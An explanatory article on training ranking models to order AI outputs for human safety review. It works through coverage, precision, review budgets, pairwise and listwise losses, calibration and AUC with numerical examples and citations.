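# Learning to rank for human review: false positives, coverage and the flagging of unsafe AI outputs

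## What a ranked review queue is, and its two kinds of error

A ranked review queue is a list of items, such as social media posts or AI outputs, that software sorts so that people can check the most suspect ones first. A model scores every item, and reviewers read from the highest score down until their time runs out. Platforms and AI companies handle far more material than anyone could read, so they use such queues. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains models to put things in order.

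*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the end of 2021, about 15,000 people at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviewed over 2 million pieces of content a day, while users shared billions. Very little of what people post breaks the rules. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on simulating Meta's review system, reports that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. Reviewers are therefore looking for something rare, and they have time to check only a small part of the content. A ranked queue can make two kinds of error. It can place a safe item high enough to take up a review, or an unsafe item so low that nobody reaches it.

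### Origins

The method comes from search engines, where thousands of pages may match a query and the user looks at perhaps ten. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle of listing documents in order of their probability of being relevant holds only under certain assumptions, mainly because it treats each document separately. Engineers traditionally wrote the ranking formulas by hand. In 2002 Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, trained one from users' clicks instead. If someone skipped the second link and clicked the third, that counted as evidence that the third belonged above the second. By 2010 a public competition at Yahoo drew more than a thousand teams. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, describe its data as 36,000 queries and 883,000 documents, with grades from professional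 editors. Each query had about 24 documents on average, and only about a quarter of the documents got the lowest grade. Moderation is harder because the queue has in effect a single query ("is this unsafe?") and a vast number of candidates, nearly all of them irrelevant.

Wiki volunteers were using model scores to direct human review before the large platforms adopted ranking. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reported that a classifier could cut the work of patrolling edits to that database by 98%. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) wrote that Facebook's AI now put the most critical content first, whereas reviewers had once taken reports in chronological order. In November of that year, Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* noted that the company had previously used AI mainly to flag and remove blatant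 violations. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* reported that user reports and model flags now went into one collection to be filtered and ranked. Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that LinkedIn had also introduced a prioritisation system for feed posts and comments. Meta still orders its queue by severity, virality and likelihood of violation.

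### Terms and a worked example

An item is the unit a reviewer judges, here a single AI output. The ranker is the model that scores each item. The queue depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. The review budget is the number of items people can review in a given period, and prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe.

Suppose an AI system produces one million outputs a day and 1,000 of them are unsafe. Prevalence is then 0.1%, close to Facebook's figure for hate speech, although Facebook's figure counts views rather than outputs. Reviewers can read 2,000 outputs a day, which would take about 15 people at Meta's pace, which works out to roughly 130 items per reviewer per day. The ranker puts 600 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers never misjudge an output and that nobody later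 reviews the outputs they didn't read.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not reviewed | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coverage, which most of the technical literature calls recall, is the share of all unsafe items that fall within the review budget. Here it is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of reviewed items that are unsafe, here 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. The other 1,400 reviewed items are false positives, which are safe items that take up a review. The false positive rate is the share of all safe items that are reviewed, here 1,400 out of 999,000, or 0.14%.

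If the reviewers drew 2,000 outputs at random, they would find about two unsafe ones. With the ranker, they find about 300 times as many, but they still spend 70% of their time on harmless outputs, and 400 unsafe outputs go unread.

The false positive rate doesn't help much in answering the question, because a perfect ranker and a useless one differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. A perfect ranker would put all 1,000 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000, and the other 1,000 reviews would go to safe ones, for a rate of 0.10%. A useless ranker that filled the whole budget with safe outputs would have a rate of 0.20%. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* makes the same point about search, where irrelevant documents are so numerous that the rate is almost zero for any query.

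Accuracy, the share of all items that a model gets right, is misleading here. Joachims noted that when relevant documents are scarce, a learner will typically score best by always answering "non-relevant". In the worked example, a program that called every output safe would be right 99.9% of the time but find no unsafe outputs. Counting the ranker's top 2,000 outputs as guesses of "unsafe" gives 1,800 mistakes and a lower accuracy of 99.82%.

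### How a queue differs from a threshold and from blocking

A ranked queue differs from a classifier with a fixed threshold, which sends an item to review whenever its score passes a set value, however many items do so. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe a common arrangement with two thresholds, in which the system removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers. They object that static thresholds do not adjust for how many posts arrive or how many reviewers are at work.

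Suppose reviewers can check 2,000 outputs a day, and the company picks a threshold that 2,000 outputs pass on an ordinary day. If traffic doubles, about 4,000 pass and half of them have to wait. If traffic halves, about 1,000 pass, and reviewers sit idle while there are unsafe outputs just below the threshold. With a ranked queue, reviewers take the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs whatever their scores, so the cut-off moves with the traffic. A live system can also pick items one at a time instead of in daily batches. Avadhanula and colleagues explain that Meta's system keeps a pool of content and picks the next item each time a reviewer becomes free.

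Automatic blocking removes the human reviewer. Wikipedia has used both automatic blocking and human review. *VEWS* (2015), a paper on detecting vandals, describes a bot called ClueBot NG that reverts the worst-scoring edits by itself, and a tool called STiki that scores edits to help trusted users revert them. A false positive in a review queue wastes a reviewer's time, but if the company in the example automatically blocked its top 2,000 outputs, 1,400 harmless answers would never reach the people who asked for them. A ranker with 30% precision can therefore be very useful for review but unfit for blocking. According to King and Gotimer, Facebook automatically removed content only in cases that its systems classified with near certainty, and left the less certain ones to people.

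If a company uses both automatic blocking and human review, the output with the highest score may not be the best one to review first. The machine decides on whatever people don't get to, so a review is most useful where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Lykouris and Weng show that, in a simple case, this means reviewing borderline posts before obvious violations. They add that some posts far from the border should also be reviewed, if posts of that type vary greatly in how harmful they turn out to be. In the worked example, the company blocks nothing automatically, so an unsafe output that nobody reads goes through. Reading from the highest score down is then the right order, as long as the scores rise with the probability of being unsafe and all unsafe outputs count equally.

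### Coverage, precision and the budget

Coverage and precision have the same number on top, the unsafe items that reviewers find. Only the divisor differs: the number of unsafe items for coverage, the review budget for precision. It follows that

coverage = precision × budget / number of unsafe items

In the example that is 0.30 × 2,000 / 1,000 = 0.60.

The formula limits the coverage any ranker can reach. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so coverage cannot exceed the budget divided by the number of unsafe items. If a new way of misusing the system spread and unsafe outputs rose from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, a perfect ranker with the same 2,000 reviews would reach only 20% coverage, leaving 8,000 unsafe outputs unread. Better training could not raise that figure. A company that tracked only precision would see 100% and could overlook the missed outputs. To get back to 60% coverage, it would need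 at least 6,000 reviews a day, or 20,000 if precision stayed at 30%.

Precision cannot reach 100% when there are fewer unsafe items than reviews. The textbook's example is a search with only eight relevant documents, where even a perfect system has a precision of 0.4 over the first 20 results. In the worked example the limit is 50%, since 1,000 unsafe outputs can fill only half of the 2,000 review places. The ranker's 30% is therefore three-fifths of the highest precision possible.

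Precision is also easier for a company to measure than coverage, because it can be calculated from the reviewers' verdicts alone. Calculating coverage requires the total number of unsafe outputs, most of which may be among the 998,000 that nobody opened.

### At a fixed budget, the two errors fall together

With a fixed review budget, catching more unsafe outputs means raising fewer false alarms, although with classifiers it usually means raising more. If a better ranker puts 601 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000 instead of 600, the extra one replaces a safe one, so false positives fall from 1,400 to 1,399 and unread unsafe outputs fall from 400 to 399.

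*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the algebra. Write K for the budget, P for the number of unsafe items and TP for the number of unsafe items that reviewers find. There are K − TP false positives and P − TP misses. Now let c be the cost of a false positive and 1 − c the cost of a miss, so that c expresses how much a wasted review matters relative to a missed harm. The total cost is

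c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

The first two terms on the right are fixed. A ranker can change only TP, and c does not affect TP. So two managers should pick the same ranker even if one thinks a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wasted review and the other thinks it is a thousand times as bad. They will disagree about how many reviewers to hire.

When the number of reviews is fixed, it therefore makes little sense to ask whether to train the queue for fewer false positives or for fewer misses. *A plug-in approach to maximising precision at the top* (2018) treats the problem formally for a fixed fraction of items. In that setting, maximising coverage is equivalent to maximising precision, and the solution is to select the items most likely to be positive.

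### Where a trade-off comes back

The argument above assumes a fixed budget. Suppose the company doubles it to 4,000 and the next 2,000 outputs contain another 150 unsafe ones. Coverage rises from 60% to 75%, precision falls from 30% to just under 19%, and false positives increase from 1,400 to 3,250. Reviewing more of the queue never lowers coverage, but each additional safe item lowers precision, and in a decent ranking safe items become more common further down. The company has to decide whether finding 150 more unsafe outputs justifies 2,000 more reviews, and that decision does depend on the relative seriousness of the two errors. Some teams also require a minimum precision. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes a way to judge classifiers under such a minimum combined with a limit on capacity. With a minimum of 25%, the company in this example could not use all 4,000 reviews even if it had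 the staff.

Giving priority to some kinds of harm can also leave fewer reviews for others. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a queue in which they multiplied a post's predicted views by a weight if it seemed to concern civic matters, health or COVID. They measured coverage as the share of widely seen posts that were reviewed, whether or not the posts broke a rule. Raising the weight increased coverage of the chosen topics but reduced coverage overall. A fairly low weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on those topics, with a modest overall loss.

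*Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies how to send a language model's mistaken answers to financial questions to reviewers. Some wrong answers show visible signs of uncertainty and others look confident. A probe, a small model that reads the language model's internal states, is better at finding the confident ones. One policy splits the review budget between visibly uncertain answers and answers that the probe scores as suspect. With a budget of 20% of answers, this policy caught about as many errors in total as ranking the whole queue by the probe's score. But for Llama-3.1-8B, where 80% of the places went to visibly uncertain answers, it caught only 16% of the confident errors, compared with 26% when the probe ranked the whole queue. If confident errors do more damage because users believe them, splitting the budget is worse despite the similar total. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues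 that priority should depend on impact, cost and what a reviewer can do about an error, as well as the chance that the answer is wrong.

One ranker can be better than another at one depth of the queue and worse at a different depth. Suppose ranker A puts 600 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000 and 120 in the top 200, while ranker B puts 540 in the top 2,000 and 180 in the top 200. With 2,000 reviews, A is better on both kinds of error. If most reviewers are away and only 200 reviews get done, B is better on both. The loss, which is the measure of error that training is meant to minimize, partly determines which ranker a company ends up with.

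## Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

Engineers train a ranker on outputs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The ranker scores these outputs, and the loss is a single number that measures how poorly the scores fit the labels. Training repeatedly adjusts the ranker's parameters by small amounts to reduce the loss.

The company in the worked example wants as many unsafe outputs as possible in the top 2,000, but it can't use that count directly as a loss. A small change in one score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the score. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), note that the common measures of search quality all have this problem because they depend only on the sorted order of the scores. Engineers therefore train on a smoother loss and expect the order to improve as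 that loss falls. Pointwise losses are computed from one output at a time, pairwise losses from two, and listwise losses from a whole list.

A list of five outputs is enough to show how they differ.

| Place | Output | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | safe | 3 |
| 2 | B | unsafe | 2 |
| 3 | C | safe | 1 |
| 4 | D | safe | 0 |
| 5 | E | unsafe | −1 |

With two reviews, people read A and B. They find B, waste a review on A and never see E. To compare losses, it helps to calculate the pull that each one exerts on B and on E, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as that output's score rises. (This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, with the sign reversed.)

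All five scores come from the same parameters, so a training step that raises E's score also raises the scores of safe outputs that resemble E. How strongly a loss pulls on each score relative to the others therefore affects which outputs move up or down the ranking. If the ranker could set the scores independently, every loss below would eventually put B and E on top.

### Pointwise losses

The usual pointwise loss for safe and unsafe labels is log loss. It converts a score s into a probability that the output is unsafe,

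σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

and equals −log σ(s) for an unsafe output and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a safe one. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 to 88%. The penalty is therefore heavy when the ranker gives an unsafe output a low probability or a safe output a high one.

The pull on an unsafe output is 1 − σ(s), the amount by which its probability falls short of 1. It is 0.12 for B and 0.73 for E. Neither figure depends on the other outputs, so both would stay the same if A's score rose from 3 to 300 or if C and D were removed from the list.

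In return, each score can be interpreted on its own. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) note in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* that log loss reaches its minimum when σ(s) equals the true probability of a positive label.

### Pairwise losses

A pairwise loss takes one unsafe output, with score u, and one safe output, with score v, and depends only on the difference u − v. The two best-known versions, which Chapelle and Chang set side by side, are

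RankSVM: max(0, 1 − (u − v))

RankNet: log(1 + exp(−(u − v)))

RankSVM, the method behind the search engine trained on clicks in 2002, uses a hinge loss. The loss is zero if the unsafe output scores at least one point higher than the safe one, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Each pair that falls short therefore adds exactly 1 to the pull on its unsafe output, however large the shortfall. Unsafe output B scores lower than A but one point higher than C and two points higher than D, so the pull on B is 1. E scores lower than all three safe outputs, so the pull on E is 3.

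*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, which uses a smooth loss. The gradient from each pair has magnitude σ(v − u), the probability that the ranker assigns to the wrong order. For E, the pairs with A, C and D contribute 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, totaling 2.59. For B, the pairs with the same three items contribute 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, totaling 1.12.

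RankNet's formula matches the Bradley-Terry model of contests, published in 1952. Each contestant has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If strength is exp(score), an unsafe output with score u beats an output with score v with probability exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v)), which equals σ(u − v). The RankNet loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. AI developers use the same loss to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. People choose the better of two answers, and training raises the probability that the chosen answer wins.

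Summing either loss over all pairs gives a smooth substitute for the number of pairs in the wrong order. The share of pairs in the right order is the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe output scores above a random safe one. In the five-output list, two of the six pairs are in the right order (B above C and B above D), so the AUC is one third.

### Listwise losses

Cao, Qin and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank* (2007), objected that pairwise training ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a whole list. Their method, ListNet, turns all the scores in a list into shares that add up to 1. In the form that Bai and colleagues give, output i has the share

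p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N))

and the loss is the average of −log p_i over the unsafe outputs. It reaches its minimum when the unsafe outputs divide everything equally and the safe ones have nothing.

In the example, B and E should each have a share of 0.50, but B has 0.23 and E has 0.01. The upward push on each score equals its shortfall, 0.27 for B and 0.49 for E. A, a safe output with a share of 0.64, receives 84% of the total downward push on safe outputs, compared with 46% under RankNet. This suits a review queue because safe outputs with very high scores are the ones that use up reviews.

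Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed a different listwise loss, ListMLE. It models a ranking as drawing outputs from the list one at a time, each with a probability proportional to exp(score) among those that remain. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of drawing them in the correct order. With only two labels, the correct order is ambiguous, so someone has to decide whether B or E comes first. If B does, the pulls are 0.77 on B and 0.97 on E. If E does, they are 0.53 on B and 0.99 on E.

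Xia and colleagues argue that ListMLE's loss is sounder than ListNet's. With two items, ListNet's loss is lowest at a particular gap between the scores and rises beyond it, so it can penalise a correct ranking because the gap is too wide. ListMLE's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on ListMLE leads to the best possible ranking when there is enough data. But their proof counts a list as wrong if even one item is out of place. That standard is much too strict for a queue of a million outputs, since swapping two harmless outputs at the bottom would count as much as missing an unsafe one.

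### LambdaRank and NDCG

Pairwise losses have the opposite weakness, because they treat every pair in a list as equally important. In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) describes a list with one relevant result at the top and another far down, which gives thirteen misordered pairs. Moving the top result down three places and the low one up five reduces the count to eleven, but a user who looks only at the first few results is worse off. If reviewers could check only the top three outputs in a queue, the same change would make them miss the one unsafe output they had been finding.

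Search engineers usually measure the quality of the top of a list with normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each item earns a gain of 2^label − 1, which is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one when there are only two labels. Dividing the gain by log₂(1 + place) makes lower places worth less. The sum over the list is the discounted cumulative gain, and NDCG is that sum divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach. For the five outputs,

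(1/log₂ 3 + 1/log₂ 6) / (1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3) = 1.018 / 1.631 = 0.62

Like any measure that depends only on order, NDCG changes in jumps as the scores change. LambdaRank, which Burges and colleagues proposed in 2006, gets around this by specifying the gradients directly instead of deriving them from a loss. It sorts the list by the current scores, takes RankNet's gradient for each pair, and multiplies it by the amount NDCG would change if the two outputs swapped places.

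| Pair | RankNet pull | Change in NDCG | LambdaRank pull | If the two swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.73 | 0.226 | 0.165 | no difference to reviewers |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.080 | 0.022 | reviewers lose B |
| B and D | 0.12 | 0.123 | 0.015 | reviewers lose B |
| E and A | 0.98 | 0.376 | 0.369 | reviewers find E as well |
| E and C | 0.88 | 0.069 | 0.061 | no difference to reviewers |
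| E and D | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.020 | no difference to reviewers |

Under LambdaRank, the total pull is 0.20 for B and 0.45 for E. The ratio between them is almost the same as under RankNet, but the pairs contribute different shares. Reviewers will read E only if it ranks above A as well as C and D, and the pair with A contributes 82% of E's pull under LambdaRank, compared with 38% under RankNet.

The weighting is less helpful for B. Reviewers already read B, so moving it above A doesn't help them find more, but that pair supplies 82% of B's LambdaRank pull. The useful pulls on B are the small ones that keep it above C and D. Over the whole list, the three pairs that affect what reviewers find account for 37% of RankNet's pull and 62% of LambdaRank's.

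NDCG gives weight to the move from second place to first because search users read from the top and may stop at any point. Burges and colleagues note that engineers can cut NDCG off at the number of results a user sees. In this example, cutting it off at two places raises the useful share of the pull to 82%. The mismatch is much greater with 2,000 reviews. Moving an unsafe output from second place to first then changes the discounted sum about 300 times as much as moving one from place 2,100 to place 1,900, although only the latter brings the output to a reviewer. According to Burges, LambdaRank also works with measures other than NDCG, so engineers can choose one that fits the review budget better.

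The pulls from all the losses are as follows.

| Loss | Pull on B | Pull on E | Ratio of E to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.12 | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| RankSVM | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| RankNet | 1.12 | 2.59 | 2.3 |
| ListNet | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| ListMLE (B first) | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| LambdaRank | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

The ratios are more informative than the sizes, since engineers can scale all the pulls by changing the step size in training. But the ratios aren't enough to tell which loss is best, because they don't show where the pull comes from.

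Burges and colleagues chose LambdaRank's rule for setting the pulls by testing ten candidates and keeping the one that worked best on their web search data. Burges later described a way to check whether the rule maximises NDCG. After training, researchers move the model's parameters slightly in random directions and see whether NDCG rises. If it falls in all of 459 directions, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it.

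LambdaMART applies the same pulls to decision trees instead of a neural network. It builds a long series of small trees, fits each new tree to the current pulls, and adds up the trees' outputs to get a score. A combination of LambdaMART rankers won the main track of the Yahoo competition in 2010. According to Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet*, the company's web search went through three generations of ranking algorithms, starting with RankNet and ending with the boosted trees that Bing was then using. LambdaMART is still a common starting point, and it is the basis of the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees.

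### One enormous list

A search engine ranks a separate list for each query. The first RankNet experiments on web search used 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each, and Burges and colleagues compared documents only with others for the same query. A review queue is in effect a single query, so a day's 1,000 unsafe and 999,000 safe outputs form 999 million unsafe-safe pairs.

Training time need not grow as fast as the number of pairs. The LambdaRank paper shows that the score adjustments from all of an output's pairs can be added up first, so that the model is updated once per output instead of once per pair. On artificial lists of 4,000 to 512,000 documents, doubling the length nearly quadrupled RankNet's training time, but slightly more than doubled it with the new method. Another option is to train on fewer pairs. *Active Sampling of Pairs and Points for Large-scale Linear Bipartite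 Ranking* (Shen and Lin, 2017) reports that training on 8,000 well-chosen pairs out of millions gave better rankings than leading methods that used every pair.

Listwise losses are harder to train on small random batches, which is the usual way to train neural networks. With an ordinary pointwise loss, the gradient from each batch is correct on average. Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization*, explains that this fails for losses such as ListNet's, which compare each item with a large set and then apply a nonlinear function to the result. ListNet takes the logarithm of a sum over the entire list, and a batch gives a biased estimate of that logarithm. The common remedy is to use very large batches, although Yang presents algorithms that don't need them. Large batches are especially difficult to use when the ranker is itself a language model. *Explain then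 Rank* (2024) notes that GPU memory limits the use of listwise losses with such models.

Small batches also make a pairwise loss less effective when harms are rare. In the worked example, a random batch of 1,000 outputs contains one unsafe output on average, and about 37% of batches contain none. Those batches have no pairs to compare, so they contribute nothing to the ranker's training.

Someone therefore has to decide which outputs to compare and how to weight the pairs, and no choice is neutral. The company could group outputs by day, by the policy they might violate or by language, and compare them only within a group. Suppose it groups them by language, and 90% of all outputs, safe and unsafe alike, are in English and 10% are in Thai. English then has 900 unsafe outputs and about 809 million pairs, while Thai has 100 unsafe outputs and about 10 million pairs. If every pair counts equally,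 English has 81 times the influence on training with nine times as many outputs. Dividing each group's loss by its number of pairs would give the two languages equal influence, which may be too much for Thai.

Groups without any unsafe outputs contribute nothing to pairwise or ListNet training. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) trained a ranker on data from the shopping site AliExpress and kept only lists in which someone had clicked on at least one item. If a company grouped outputs by user or conversation, nearly every group would be free of unsafe outputs, so the ranker would learn nothing from most of the safe outputs, whereas a pointwise loss would use all of them.

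Grouping outputs by language can also leave their scores on different scales, because training never compares Thai outputs with English ones. The ranker could add 5 points to every Thai score without changing the order within each language or the loss. But reviewers work from one merged queue, where the Thai outputs would all move up and could take most of the 2,000 places. Search engines don't face this problem because they don't merge the results of unrelated queries.

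### Scores without an absolute meaning

The same weakness affects an ungrouped list, but does less harm. Subtracting 5 from every score in the five-output example leaves the pulls from RankSVM, RankNet, ListNet, ListMLE and LambdaRank unchanged. Only log loss responds, with its pulls on the two unsafe outputs rising from 0.12 and 0.73 to 0.95 and nearly 1, because the ranker now gives both a probability below 5%.

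Burges and colleagues chose this property for RankNet so that the model would not have to learn something that has no effect on the order. The drawback is that the level of the scores is arbitrary. Bai and colleagues trained identical neural networks with different losses on Web30K, a public set of search data, and treated the scores as probabilities. The network trained with log loss had an average log loss of 0.60 on the test data, and the one trained with ListNet's loss had 23.77. Predicting 50% for every document would have given 0.69. Yet the two networks ranked almost equally well, with NDCG over the first ten results of 0.463 and 0.458.

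Arbitrary score levels do no harm if reviewers always take the top 2,000 outputs from a single queue. They matter if the company also uses the scores for something else, such as alerting a manager whenever an output scores above 2. If it retrains the ranker overnight and all the scores rise by one point, the queue stays in the same order, but every output that used to score between 1 and 2 now triggers an alert. Without retraining, identical outputs get identical scores every day, but a score of 2 may still go with a higher risk on Monday than on Tuesday if training compared outputs only within the same day. Bai and colleagues add that scores from ranking losses can drift without limit when a company keeps retraining its model.

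Calibration fixes this by converting scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. Among outputs with a calibrated probability of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be unsafe. Platt scaling replaces each score s with σ(as + b), choosing a and b to fit a set of labelled outputs. The order stays the same as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It can't reverse the order of two outputs, but it may give them the same probability.

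Bajger and colleagues extend the idea to groups. They train the ranker first, then a small second model that takes the ranker's score and facts about the setting, such as the customer's device or country. The second model receives no facts about the item itself, and training penalises it whenever its probability falls as the score rises. Both constraints help keep each list in order. In tests on two shopping sites, their method reduced calibration error within devices or countries by more than 10% compared with other methods.

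In their setting, calibration does not change the order within a list, because everything in a list shares the same device or country. In a merged review queue, calibrating each language separately would improve the order by removing the arbitrary gap between Thai and English scores. To do this, the company would need labels in every language. It would also need labels for outputs with low scores, which it does not get when people read the queue only from the top.

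Another option is to train with both log loss and a listwise loss, which puts the scores on a fixed scale. Bai and colleagues show that log loss and ListNet's loss partly conflict. For an item with true probability P, log loss pushes the score towards log P − log(1 − P), while ListNet pushes it towards log P plus any constant. For rare harms, these targets are nearly the same over most of the queue, since log(1 − P) is close to zero when P is small. They differ near the top, where P can be large. The researchers removed the conflict by replacing exp(s) with σ(s) in ListNet's formula. Google deployed the result in YouTube search, where it improved both the ranking and the click predictions.

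### Where pointwise training holds its own

Pointwise training needs no groups, works with small batches and produces scores on a fixed scale. These advantages make it a good choice for a review queue when it ranks as well as the alternatives, which it sometimes does. Log loss did slightly better than ListNet's loss on Web30K in the experiment above, but worse on Yahoo and Istella, the two other datasets that Bai and colleagues tried. Istella is the closest of the three to moderation, since only 3.7% of its documents are relevant, compared with 49% in Web30K and 78% in Yahoo. But even that is 37 times the prevalence in the worked example, so these results don't establish which loss is better for rare harms.

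Shen and Lin give a theoretical reason to expect reasonable results from pointwise training, provided that it corrects for the imbalance between the classes. They compare RankSVM with an ordinary support vector machine, a classifier that applies the hinge to single items. For any unsafe score u and safe score v,

max(0, 1 − (u − v)) ≤ ½ max(0, 1 − 2u) + ½ max(0, 1 + 2v)

The left side is RankSVM's loss for the pair, and each term on the right side depends on only one output. Summing the inequality over all pairs counts each unsafe output's term once for every safe output, and each safe output's term once for every unsafe output. In the worked example, every unsafe output therefore needs 999 times the weight of a safe one. With that weighting, lowering the pointwise loss also lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. Shen and Lin conclude that the weighted pointwise machine is a reasonable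 baseline for large ranking problems.

This upper bound doesn't guarantee equal quality, and it can be far too high. For E and A, both sides equal 5. If every score rises by 10, the order doesn't change and the left side is still 5, but the right side becomes 13.5. Shen and Lin also cite earlier work in which the pointwise machine ranked worse than RankSVM when both classes had equal weight. Their own method, which trains on selected pairs, usually beat both pointwise and pairwise competitors on 14 datasets.

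With log loss, class weights affect the order only when the ranker is too simple, or has too little data, to learn all the true probabilities. If it can learn them, giving unsafe outputs 999 times the weight adds log 999, or about 6.9, to every score and leaves the order unchanged. A ranker that can't learn them all will make some errors, and a pointwise loss does not depend on whether those errors fall near the 2,000th place or far below it.

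## Matching the loss to the number of items reviewed

In principle, a company doesn't need a different ranker if its budget grows from 2,000 reviews a day to 10,000, because a single ordering is best for every budget. That ordering also gives the highest AUC. Real rankers fall short of it, and the loss matters because it affects where in the queue they fall short.

### One ordering for every budget

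Let q be the probability that an output is unsafe, given everything the ranker can observe about it. The ideal queue lists outputs from highest q to lowest. Any score that rises whenever q rises produces the same queue, so picking outputs for a fixed number of reviews doesn't require calibrated scores, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes.

Reviewers who can read 2,000 outputs maximize the expected number of unsafe outputs they find by reading the 2,000 with the highest q. That expected number is the sum of q over the outputs they read, so replacing an output with q = 20% with one with q = 30% raises it by 0.1. Once they are reading the 2,000 with the highest q, no swap can raise it further. The same argument holds for any number of reviews, and the top 2,000 are always among the top 10,000, so reviewers can use the same ranked list for every budget.

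For AUC, suppose the labels of the same two outputs are independent. The chance that the 30% output is unsafe and the 20% output is safe is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Placing the 30% output higher is therefore right more often than wrong, and the difference between these chances, 0.10, equals the difference in q. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, prove that any increasing function of q maximises AUC. Their formula for a ranker's shortfall from that maximum adds up the differences in q over all the pairs it puts in the wrong order. Ranking a 29% output above a 30% output therefore adds a tenth as much to the shortfall as ranking a 20% output above a 30% output.

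The theorem compares rankers that have the same information. A ranker that also reads the user's prompt has a different q for each output and may find more unsafe outputs. The theorem also counts all unsafe outputs equally, which a company may not want if some harms are much worse than others.

### How pointwise losses reach it

Only labels can be observed, not q, but log loss is lowest when the ranker's probability equals q. A flexible enough ranker with enough data therefore reaches the ideal ordering without comparing pairs of outputs. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, shows how close the loss must be to its minimum for the ordering to be close to ideal. The result covers losses whose penalty for a wrong probability grows at least as fast as the square of the error. These include log loss, exponential loss and squared loss, but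 not the ordinary hinge loss, because minimising it doesn't produce estimates of q.

The proof for log loss has three steps. First, the AUC shortfall is at most the average error in the ranker's probabilities divided by π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. Second, the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error. Third, giving an output the wrong probability adds at least twice the squared error to the expected log loss. Together these give

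AUC shortfall ≤ √(excess log loss) / (√2 × π(1 − π))

where the excess is the amount by which the ranker's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. As the excess approaches zero, the AUC approaches its maximum.

The bound is very loose for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the square root is multiplied by about 708, so the bound is informative (below 1) only if the excess is under two millionths. For comparison, a ranker that gave every output a probability of 0.1% would have a log loss of 0.0079.

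An earlier bound by Kotłowski and colleagues, which Agarwal restates, avoids this problem by weighting the classes. Each unsafe output gets the weight 1/(2π) and each safe one 1/(2(1 − π)). In the worked example, the ratio of these weights is 999 to 1, the same as in Shen and Lin's weighting. The AUC shortfall is then at most twice the square root of the excess weighted loss, whatever the prevalence, so an excess of 0.000025 guarantees an AUC within 0.01 of the best. The company has to estimate the prevalence to set the weights, and Agarwal points out that the numerical guarantee doesn't strictly hold when the prevalence is estimated.

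When the review budget is fixed, errors in the predicted probabilities matter only if they move an output across the cut-off. Rating an output at 60% instead of 90% makes no difference if reviewers read it either way. The choice of loss, like the choice of class weights, therefore matters when the ranker is too simple or has too little data to learn the ideal ordering, which is common with rare harms. It also matters when the company has a goal other than finding as many unsafe outputs as possible.

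### What a high AUC can hide

AUC is the area under the curve that plots coverage against the false positive rate as reviewers move down the queue. With 2,000 reviews, the false positive rate never exceeds 0.2%, so more than 99% of the curve's width corresponds to outputs that nobody will read.

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the unsafe outputs have a higher average. An AUC of 0.99 then puts the averages 3.29 standard deviations apart. The cut-off that selects 2,000 outputs for review is 2.99 standard deviations above the safe average. About 0.14% of safe outputs and 62% of unsafe ones score above it.

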